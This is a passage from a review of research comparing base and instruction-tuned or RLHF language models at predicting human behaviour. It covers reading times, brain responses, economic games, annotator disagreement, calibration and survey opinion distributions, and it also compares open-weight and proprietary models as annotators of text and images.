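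Falcon's tuned models had supervised training, while the Llama 2 chat models also had RLHF. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that the Llama models tended to do worse after tuning and suggest that RLHF might be the cause. With so few model families, the difference could also come from the data or the base models. Asking the tuned models to continue a sentence in simple grammar helped, but small base models still did better.

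In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) looked at brain activity as well as reading times. They used models' internal representations to predict brain scans of people reading or listening to stories and sentences. Instruction tuning improved the predictions by a relative average of 6.2%, but the absolute changes can be very small. For example, the correlation rose from 0.220 for LLaMA-13B to 0.229 for its tuned version, Vicuna-13B.

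To find out where the gain came from, Aw and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the same examples with and without the instructions. Both versions improved, but the one with instructions improved more, so learning to follow instructions seems to have helped beyond the effect of the extra text. For half of the models, tuning either didn't improve results on reading times or made them worse. Only one of the 17 tuned models, StableVicuna-13B, had RLHF, so the brain result mostly reflects supervised training.

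Later work has not clearly confirmed it. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that larger base models predicted brain responses better, while tuned versions had no advantage over base models of the same size.

### Predicting what people do or what they should do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, offer an explanation for when tuning helps. Raters reward answers they approve of, so tuning may push a model towards describing how people should act (normative) rather than how they do act (descriptive). The model may then predict people better when they follow the norm and worse when they depart from it.

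They tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which loses value while they argue. The researchers read the probability each model gave to a decision such as "accept" and correlated it with what people did. They also tested the models on games played only once and on choices between lotteries. The table shows how often the base model and the tuned model had the higher correlation, leaving out pairs where the models rarely gave a valid answer or both predicted people poorly.

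| Task | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The result also changed within a single game. In bargaining, tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. The same reversal occurred in negotiation and persuasion.

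Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage. They won about five times as often as tuned models when both received plain text, and the ratio was slightly higher when both received the tuned model's chat template, which the base model had never been trained on. The advantage was large in bargaining, where the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Since correlation is not very sensitive to overconfidence, these differences support the view that tuning changes more than how confident the models' predictions are.

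For one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player has a reason to switch. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. Tuned models were closer to the equilibrium in games where people were also fairly close to it, as the normative explanation predicts.

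Another possible explanation is that base models are better at picking up patterns from the long history that multi-round games provide. That would produce the reversal after the first round even if tuning had not shifted the model toward approved behavior. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among the questions they leave open. In addition, the human players faced language models instead of other people, and every pair of models was open-weight.

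These results may be consistent with Psych-201, where economic games had the smallest loss from post-training. That domain includes both the repeated matrix games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. If base models do better on one and tuned models on the other, the average difference would be close to zero. Psych-201 also measures the size of the difference, whereas a count of wins does not.

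### How far the conflict dissolves

Different measures could account for much of the disagreement over GPT-3. Suppose people choose the right verb 95%, 90% and 80% of the time in three types of sentence. A tuned model is right 90%, 70% and 30% of the time, and a base model 94%, 95% and 96%. The tuned model's correlation with people is 1, because its accuracy falls on the same types of sentence as theirs, while the base model's is −0.98. But the tuned model makes far too many mistakes, so it predicts people's answers less well, with an average NLL of 0.56 compared with 0.41 for the base model. Kristensen-McLachlan's team would call the tuned model more human-like, and Binz's team would choose the base model.

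The real davinci models may have differed in this way. The RLHF model got only 28% of the hardest sentences right, which is worse than guessing, and the correlation doesn't show whether people did nearly as badly.

The age of the models could also matter. The loss Binz and colleagues found was close to zero for Qwen2 and grew with each later generation. The mixed results for Llama 2 and Falcon on reading times fit this pattern. If earlier post-training did little harm, a benefit in a model from 2022 would not be very surprising. But Binz and colleagues measured the trend only within the Qwen family, and GPT-3 is older than any model they tested.

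The kind of task probably matters too. Shapira's results suggest that tuned models do relatively well on single decisions without any history, and most color, sound and object ratings are decisions of this kind. Psych-201 mostly asks a model to continue a long session, where base models would have the advantage. This could explain why tuned models did better at naming colors and comparing objects but worse at predicting participants. Researchers could test this by scoring the first response in each Psych-201 transcript separately from the rest.

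A different measure can't fully explain the GPT-3 result, because the RLHF model had difficulty with the same sentences as people did and the original davinci did not. RLHF, different pretraining or the prompt could have caused that difference. OpenAI has withdrawn both models, so outside researchers can't score them again with another measure or give the original davinci worked examples.

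## Capturing disagreement between annotators

Annotation projects often collect several labels for each item and find that people disagree. A model that replaces a whole group of annotators should therefore predict how their labels would divide, not just how one person would respond. When researchers read models' probabilities directly, base models match the human split better than their tuned versions do. Tuned models do much better when they can state percentages instead, so some of the conflict between studies again comes from how researchers obtain the predictions.

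### Why split labels can carry information

In the Gab Hate Corpus, several people labeled each social media post. Half of the annotators for one post, which refers to "The minority that will outbreed you and make you the minority," called it hate speech. The post contains no slur or call for violence, so its label depends on whether an annotator thinks it demeans a group of people, which the annotation guidelines also count as hate speech. Because the annotators split evenly, a majority vote could not produce a label.

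Annotators can disagree on perceptual labels for similar reasons. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of a photo of an animal that people could reasonably label as a cat or a dog.

Some disagreement is error. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish legitimate variation between annotators from mistakes such as misclicks and misread instructions. Random mistakes would not depend on the text, so one way to check for systematic disagreement is to test whether a model can learn to predict it from the text. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa-V3, a small language model, to predict the share of annotators who would apply a label. Its predicted variance correlated with human variance at 0.55 for hate speech, so much of that disagreement must be systematic. For preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation was only 0.02, but the model had less training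 data for that task.

Annotators are similarly split on preference-tuning data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two collections of human preferences. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, level of detail or an unclear request.

Reward models can miss disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined scores from HelpSteer2, where people score answers from 1 to 5. The model scored two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favor one answer almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. The experiment covered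 only reward models, so it shows how RLHF could hide disagreement but not how much it does so in practice.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Ni and colleagues tested whether models can predict disagreement between annotators, using five datasets. One was the Gab Hate Corpus, one contained preferences between chatbot answers, and three contained judgments of whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. They compared pairs of RLHF and RLVR models, which they describe as sharing a base model, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They tested the RLHF models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also tested every model with and without examples, and with predictions given either as percentages or as repeated samples, for a total of 60 settings.

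For each dataset, the researchers tested the models on 1,000 random items and on 200 divisive ones, where between a third and half of the annotators chose the minority label. The RLVR model came closer to the human distribution in 62% of comparisons on the random items, but in only 18% on the divisive ones.

The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators on the divisive items. The results are for stated percentages without examples, averaged over the five model sizes.

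| Dataset | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, step by step | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The RLVR models did worse than RLHF models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five datasets they did better than RLHF models that answered directly. The 18% figure therefore seems to depend on letting the RLHF models reason. With examples in the prompt, the RLVR models did worse than the RLHF models that answered directly on four of the five datasets.

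None of these results is good in absolute terms. The true shares all lie between a third and two-thirds, so always answering 50% would give an average gap of at most 0.167, smaller than every gap in the table. That strategy would do badly on ordinary items, and the models had no information that the researchers had picked divisive ones. Still, the gaps show that the models often failed to identify these items as divisive.

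Step-by-step reasoning brought RLHF models closer to the human distribution in 70% of comparisons on divisive items and 72% on random ones. Forcing RLVR models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. Reasoning itself is therefore unlikely to explain the RLVR models' weaker performance.

To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 posts on which two of the largest models, the RLVR model DeepSeek-R1 and the RLHF model DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 on 87.5% of these posts. R1's predictions tended to rest on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, whereas V3's took into account how readers with different backgrounds might react. One post accused technology companies of plotting to steal an election for "the left". R1 did not classify the left as a protected group, but V3's reasoning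 included the possibility that people on the left might find the post offensive.

If RLHF models generally predict more disagreement, they would do better on divisive posts and worse on the rest, which fits the reversal between the two sets of items. This would not mean that they are better at identifying which posts are divisive. The closest measure of that ability is the correlation between predicted and actual variance. RLVR models did better on it in 40% of comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant.

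The percentages that models stated were closer to the human distribution than sampled labels were in 98% of comparisons on divisive items and 93% on random ones. However, they had the better F1 score for the majority label in only 28%. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. When sampling, Ni and colleagues asked for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that correctly estimated a 60/40 split should therefore give the same label all ten times, which would look like a prediction of no disagreement.

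The study included no base model, so it can't show whether RLHF made predictions of disagreement better or worse. The results are better read as a comparison between reasoning models and ordinary chat models, because the study doesn't cleanly isolate RLVR. Four of the five RLVR models are "distilled" versions of R1, meaning smaller models trained on R1's outputs, so they may have acquired its behavior by imitation. The smallest RLHF model comes from the Tülu 3 family, whose post-training also includes an RLVR stage.

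The distilled models seem to have a narrower range of possible answers. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens that are plausible under the model. On exam questions, distilled Llama models had a lower branching factor than chat models at every answer length compared, including at the start of the answer.

### Base models and their tuned versions

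Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, made the comparison that Ni's team did not. They took the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models, read the probability of each permitted answer, and rescaled these to add up to one. They then measured the distance from the target distribution by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

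which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For scale, a 95/5 split is about 0.10 away from a 60/40 split with natural logarithms, or 0.14 with base-2 logarithms. The table shows five of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B, base | Gemma 3 12B, tuned | Qwen3 14B, base | Qwen3 14B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.093 | 0.405 | 0.087 | 0.131 |
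| Film ratings | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| Interest in books | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.061 | 0.247 |
| Opinions across countries | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

The tuned version did worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn task, which involves no human judgment. Sorensen's team attributes most of the decline to tuned models putting nearly all their probability on a few answers.

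The same models also became less well calibrated. A calibrated model that gives answers 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. To measure the error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share that are right. In these tests, "right" mostly means matching what an individual person answered. A model that is 95% confident in answers that people choose 60% of the time has an error of 0.35.

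On individual answers to the World Values Survey, tuning raised this error from 0.015 to 0.223 for Gemma and from 0.020 to 0.191 for Qwen. On all five datasets, both models had higher errors after tuning. Llama's error also rose on this survey, but only from 0.012 to 0.024, and it fell on the other four datasets. Post-training therefore does not always cause severe miscalibration. Sorensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as earlier evidence that tuning can harm calibration.

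A well-calibrated model can still fail to capture disagreement between annotators. Ni and colleagues point out that if the task is to predict the majority label, a model can be fully confident, always right and therefore perfectly calibrated, even when 40% of annotators disagreed with that label.

Tuned models also give less varied answers when they write freely. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, then grouped similar answers. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model. But the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so two answers that made the same point in different words could count as different. The questions also have correct answers,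 so more variety doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to people.

Counting only valid answers gives a more useful comparison of base and tuned models. Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of 22 tasks that have many correct responses. When the prompt only described the task, tuned models averaged 11.7 different valid answers and base models averaged 5.8, since base models often failed to give a valid answer. When the prompt also included three examples, tuned models averaged 20.7 and base models averaged 44.2. Base models can therefore produce a wider range of valid answers, but they need examples to do so.

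Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, gave tuned models a fairer chance to express disagreement. They combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices, judgments and other responses, and asked tuned models to state percentages while reading base models' probabilities. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ an even split between the options, the score is in essence

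$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and predicting an even split scores zero. Under these conditions, tuning raised the score of Qwen 2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6, and tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters generally beat their base versions. However, the base versions of OLMo 2 did better at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

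Across 13 pairs of models, tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose (r = −0.94). It disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8 (1 is an even split). With two options, 0.8 means that about 76% of people chose one answer and 24% the other. Above 0.8, base models did better than tuned ones.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuned models' more concentrated answers lowered their scores by 1.74 points. The rest of the effect of tuning, probably from better instruction following, raised their scores by 6.46 points.

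The crossover isn't evidence that base models can identify divisive questions. To avoid dividing by zero, Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator for each question with the average for its dataset. If that average is 0.3, a model that always predicts an even split scores 83 on a question that divides people 55/45 and −50 on one that divides them 95/5. A base model with nearly even predictions would therefore score best on divisive questions even if it couldn't distinguish them from the rest. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so this effect could account for much of the crossover.

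SimBench also gives reason to doubt that Ni's findings about reasoning apply beyond labeling. DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5, slightly above the 32.9 of a version of DeepSeek-V3. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and barely changed V3's. Most of these questions are about the respondents themselves or their choices, and reasoning may help less with such questions than with why a post might offend someone.

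### Survey answers at each stage of tuning

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used three surveys to follow OLMo 2 7B through post-training. The Wellcome Global Monitor covers attitudes to science and health around the world, OpinionQA covers public opinion in the United States, and the World Values Survey covers moral and social values in many countries. Each version of the model stated a percentage for every answer. The score is based on the earth mover's distance, with 100 for a perfect match. The table also gives the scores after a regression adjusted the percentages.

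| Survey | Percentages | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | As stated | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Wellcome | Adjusted | 83.9 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| OpinionQA | As stated | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| OpinionQA | Adjusted | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| World Values | As stated | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| World Values | Adjusted | 80.3 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 86.5 |

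Before the adjustment, post-training lowered agreement on the Wellcome survey and OpinionQA but raised it slightly on the World Values Survey. Most of the loss came from SFT, which reduced agreement by more than 13 points on each of the first two surveys. The preference stage, DPO, lowered one score by 4.7 points and raised the other two by 0.6 and 1.9.

RLVR lowered all three scores, and the same stage had erased most of this model's gain on object similarity. But when Kambhatla's team sampled answers instead of asking for percentages, RLVR raised agreement on two of the three surveys. The overall change from base to finished model went in the same direction with both methods on every survey, so that result is less sensitive to the method.

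The comparison involves one small model and very few questions. The test set contains only about a tenth of the three surveys' 92 questions. That is one or two from the Wellcome survey and about four from each of the others, although each question has separate results for many demographic groups.

### Lost information or poor calibration

A simple correction to a model's answers should restore its agreement with people if tuning has only made it overconfident, but no correction can recover information about how opinions divide if tuning has erased it.

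The regression that Kambhatla and colleagues used is one such correction. Suppose a model assigns 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% to four answers, and the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. The regression treats these as four separate pairs and estimates the human share that usually goes with each stated share. It then adjusts the model's percentages for new questions and rescales them to add up to 100%. Across 15 models and several ways of asking, this improved agreement in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3 points on average. The error usually leveled off once the regression had been fitted to 1 to 10 human distributions.

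The regression can also improve a score without using the model's predictions, so this is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it looks. If the regression finds no useful pattern in the predictions, it gives every answer the same share, which is often closer to human opinion than an overconfident prediction. That seems to have happened on the World Values Survey, where 8 of the 14 models that stated percentages had exactly the same adjusted score, 80.3. The very small Llama 3.2 1B also scored 80.3 on this survey with sampled answers, both before and after adjustment.

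The same small model scored 81.8 on the Wellcome survey before and after adjustment. If an even split also scores 81.8, 22 of the 25 points the finished OLMo model gained there would come from flattening its answers and only about 3 from information in the model. On OpinionQA, the corresponding score appears to be 88.4, higher than any of OLMo's scores in the table. Much of the gap that regression closes may therefore be weak evidence of what the model has retained.

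Other evidence that information survives tuning doesn't have this problem. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on about 38,800 sequences of varied human answers and other data with many valid outputs, then tested them on new datasets. The training reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.083 to 0.069 for base models and from 0.228 to 0.069 for instruction-tuned models. It may have taught the models something new about how people differ, but it's unlikely to have replaced everything that tuning had supposedly erased.

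Models' inconsistency can also show which items divide annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models disagreed with one another more on texts where human coders disagreed. Most models also changed their labels more often on these texts when the researchers reworded the prompt. Even when a model gives a confident label each time, changes in its labels across prompts can therefore indicate that a text is hard to classify.

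When Sorensen's team put examples of the desired answers in the prompt, tuned models were significantly less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting a person's preferences between chatbot answers, which is close to what preference tuning teaches. As in Psych-201, overconfidence alone can't explain the lower accuracy. Tuning may have made the models worse at using the examples.

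Even when a model is mainly overconfident, adjusting its temperature may not be enough, because a single temperature flattens its predictions by the same rule whether annotators agree or disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested this on 9,553 comments that five annotators had each rated for the severity of cyberbullying. When the annotators disagreed, a model with an adjusted temperature still put most of its probability on one level of severity, whereas a model trained on the full distribution of labels predicted a distribution shaped like the annotators' ratings.

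The most practical way to predict disagreement is to ask a tuned model for percentages and adjust them using a few items that many people have labeled. The adjusted predictions should be tested against an even split on new items, because a large improvement could come entirely from the adjustment.

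## Open-weight and proprietary models as annotators of text and images

Researchers who need labels usually use a finished model, either paying to send each text to a proprietary one or running an open-weight one on their own machines. In recent tests, proprietary models had a small lead in labeling political texts and a larger one in describing images in detail, but neither group consistently agreed better with people about how images look.

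### Early comparisons with ChatGPT

Open-weight models were already competitive on some annotation tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with several open-weight models on 11 tasks. These included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and whether its writer wanted to repeal a particular law. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with trained student annotators and also hired crowd workers to label the same texts.

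GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on all 11 tasks. LLaMA 2 70B beat them on nine, the most of any open-weight model, and beat GPT-3.5 on five. The accuracy figures cover only texts on which both trained annotators agreed, so they don't measure how well the models handled texts on which they disagreed.

This comparison comes closer than later ones to contrasting models with and without RLHF. OpenAI had used RLHF on its chat models, whereas Flan-T5 and the version of LLaMA 1 in the study had only supervised training. But the models also differed greatly in size and pretraining, and settings had a large effect. Lowering the LLaMA 1 model's temperature from the default 0.9 to 0.2 raised its accuracy on one task from 53.7% to 70.7%, making the gap between the models much smaller.

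Fine-tuning on the task also removed much of the difference. After Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Flan-T5 model on human labels, it matched or beat the untuned GPT-3.5 on all but one task. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 too, it moved ahead again.

### Thirty-four tasks in political science

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, May 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 34 tasks from political science. These include judging whether a tweet is uncivil and identifying which policy area a party manifesto discusses or what kind of attack a news report describes. Most tasks have 500 items. Hilbig ran five models on a laptop and four others through an API, which lets a program send requests to a company's service.

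| Model | Where it ran | Weights | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | Proprietary | 0.668 | 0.777 |
| gpt-5.5 | API | Proprietary | 0.660 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | Open | 0.648 | 0.770 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | API | Open | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | Open | 0.639 | 0.762 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | API | Proprietary | 0.632 | 0.748 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Laptop | Open | 0.629 | 0.740 |
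| Qwen3 14B | Laptop | Open | 0.608 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Laptop | Open | 0.593 | 0.744 |

For tasks with several labels, Hilbig calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This can make F1 much lower than accuracy. On a task with 50 possible political issues, gpt-5.5 gave the right label 94.6% of the time but had an F1 of only 0.547. The gap between models also depends on the measure. Claude's lead over Gemma 4 31B is 0.020 in F1 but only 0.007 in accuracy, or about seven more correct labels per thousand.

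To see whether the ranking depended on the choice of tasks, Hilbig recalculated the differences for many random resamples of the 34 tasks. Claude's lead over Gemma 4 31B had a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.038, so it is probably real for tasks like these. The interval for gpt-5.5's lead over Gemma was −0.007 to 0.033, so Gemma may be just as good.

Different models led on different tasks. When Hilbig compared the best API model with the best local model on each task, the API model led by an average of 0.015, and the local model matched or beat it on 9 of the 34 tasks. Hilbig chose these models after seeing their scores, so someone who had to choose in advance would do a little worse. The local group also had an advantage because it had five models to choose from, while the API group had four.

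API models had the clearest advantage on complex tasks, which had at least eight labels in regular use or several outputs per item. The best API models averaged 0.605 there, and the best local models 0.555. On simple tasks, which had fewer than three labels and short instructions, the averages were 0.740 and 0.735. Local models did comparatively well at spotting both populist language in manifestos and attempts to play down the threat of COVID, but comparatively badly at coding policy areas and protest demands.

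DeepSeek releases V4 Pro's weights under the MIT license, so the API group is not entirely proprietary. Counting V4 Pro as open-weight would raise the number of tasks on which an open-weight model came first from 9 to 11. The average gap of 0.015 would shrink or stay the same, because the proprietary side would lose a candidate on every task and the open-weight side would gain one.

All these scores measure agreement with a single label for each item. Many of the labels come from public datasets, and Hilbig could not rule out that some models had seen them in training.

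### Other differences between the models

The models in Hilbig's study differed in several ways besides access to their weights:

| | Local models | OpenAI models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14–31 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1.6 trillion |
| Reasoning before the answer | Off | Medium | Not stated | Off |
| Control of answer format | Instructions in the prompt | Strict template | Forced tool call | JSON mode |
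| Maximum output | 1,024 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

At least four of the five local models were also quantized to about four bits per parameter. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, which lets a model with 31 billion parameters fit on a laptop, but it can make answers slightly worse. Hilbig did not compare quantized and full-precision versions of the same model, so the effect of quantization in this study is unknown.

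Model size doesn't explain the ranking well. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 50 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, although it uses only 49 billion of them per token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The two had almost identical average scores, both with reasoning off. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a lead either, since gpt-5.4-nano used it and finished behind both Gemma models.

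The stricter control of API models' answers probably made little difference to the main results, because only 95 of 147,825 answers across all nine models were unusable. Format became a serious problem when Hilbig put ten items in one prompt. Gemma 4 26B then gave unusable answers for 72% of items on one task, and gpt-5.5 did so for 68% on another. A comparison based on such prompts could favor either open-weight or proprietary models, depending on the task.

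Even among open-weight models, the best annotator is hard to predict. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four political science tasks, using the same hardware and quantization level. The best model varied by task, and medium-sized models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family. Asking a model to adopt a persona or reason step by step sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. These choices also interacted, so a prompt that improved one model's labels could make another's worse.

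McLaren and colleagues point out that much earlier work compared open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with proprietary models that typically have more than 100 billion. Such comparisons exaggerated the advantage of proprietary models. Hilbig's comparisons are fairer because they include local models of up to 31 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion.

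Preference tuning does not distinguish the open-weight models from the proprietary ones. The version names of Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small mark them as instruction-tuned, and Qwen3's optional reasoning mode comes from post-training. DeepSeek says it post-trained V4 by training separate specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combining their skills in a single model. Hilbig's study therefore compares nine post-trained models whose developers used different and partly undisclosed methods.

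### Ratings of words

Proprietary models had a larger lead in rating words. In their 2025 guide to collecting such ratings, Conde and colleagues say that proprietary models did significantly better in their experience. In their worked example, models rated how familiar 2,545 English words are on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.82 with two sets of human ratings, which correlated with each other at 0.80. The open-weight Llama 3.1 8B's best result was about 0.20 below GPT-4o-mini's.

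That gap is not much larger than the effect of small changes in method. Removing a colon and quotation marks around the word lowered the correlation by 0.12. Llama's score was 0.30 lower when the researchers took its most likely rating instead of averaging the possible ratings, weighted by probability. A study that did this for every model would have made Llama look far worse.

Most of Llama's disadvantage disappeared after training on human ratings. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 1,500 of the words and tested them on the rest. Llama's correlation with the two sets of human ratings rose by 0.22 and 0.30, which left it only slightly behind GPT-4o-mini. Llama probably learned what the researchers meant by familiarity and how people use the scale, since 1,500 ratings seem unlikely to have taught it how familiar a thousand other words are.

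A more powerful proprietary model will not necessarily agree with people better. In the guide, GPT-4.5 did worse than both GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Conde and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had focused on programming ability when developing GPT-4.5, though they could not check this.

Contamination is a particular concern because both sets of familiarity ratings were public long before the models existed. If GPT-4o-mini's training data included more of these ratings than Llama's, or if GPT-4o-mini memorized them better, some of its lead would come from memorization. Conde and colleagues recommend testing models on newly collected ratings for this reason. They use "base model" for any model they have not fine-tuned on ratings, including GPT-4o-mini, so their results do not compare models before and after post-training.

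### Contrast and color in photographs

Models that accept images can judge what a picture looks like without a description. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six such models with 20 people. The images showed ten scenes, each processed in seven ways to fit a wide range of brightness onto a screen. People saw two versions of a scene at a time on a calibrated display in a dark room and chose which had more contrast, which was more colorful and which they preferred. The models received the same kind of choice three times for each pair.

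The researchers converted the choices into scales using Thurstone's method, which places two images at the same position if people are evenly split between them, and further apart the more consistently people choose one over the other. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scale and the human one, and how often the model's choices changed between repeats.

| Model | Weights | Contrast | Colorfulness | Overall preference | Choices that changed |
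|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 | 1–2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.54–0.64 | 3–10% |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 4–9% |
| Grok 4.1 | Proprietary | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.54–0.64 | 7–8% |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | Open | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.64 | 13–18% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Open | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 | 3–6% |

Neither the open-weight nor the proprietary models were better on every measure. The open-weight Qwen model was best on contrast and tied for best on colorfulness, while the proprietary GPT-5.2 was best on overall preference. On colorfulness, both open-weight models beat three of the four proprietary ones. Claude's colorfulness choices were also closer to Qwen's than to those of Gemini, another proprietary model. Claude disagreed with Qwen on only 15% of comparisons and with Gemini on 39%.

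These correlations are less precise than they look because each compares the order of just seven processing methods. For seven items without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{56},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the human and model ranks of method $i$. Swapping two neighbors in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.96. A value of 0.86 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.98, which includes most of the other scores in the table. The study can show that Gemini's 0.11 on colorfulness is poor, but it can't establish that Qwen judges contrast better than GPT-5.2.

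A model can give highly consistent answers that don't match people's. Claude changed its choices on contrast less than 2% of the time, yet their correlation with people's choices was only 0.54. GPT-5.2 was less consistent on overall preference but agreed with people much better. High consistency is easy in principle, since a model that always chose the first image would never change its answer.

GPT-5.2 also seems to have reached preferences similar to people's while weighting contrast and colorfulness differently. Mehmood and colleagues estimated how much each attribute contributed to overall preference. People and most of the models gave more weight to colorfulness, but GPT-5.2 gave more weight to contrast. With only ten scenes, a model could rank the seven methods in nearly the right order while relying on the wrong property, and might then do worse on other photographs.

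### Choosing between generated images

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson found that a proprietary model clearly outperformed an open-weight one at comparing generated images, but a small specialist model also did well. They asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images made from the same prompt and judge which was better overall and on six attributes, including style, anatomy and whether the requested objects appeared.

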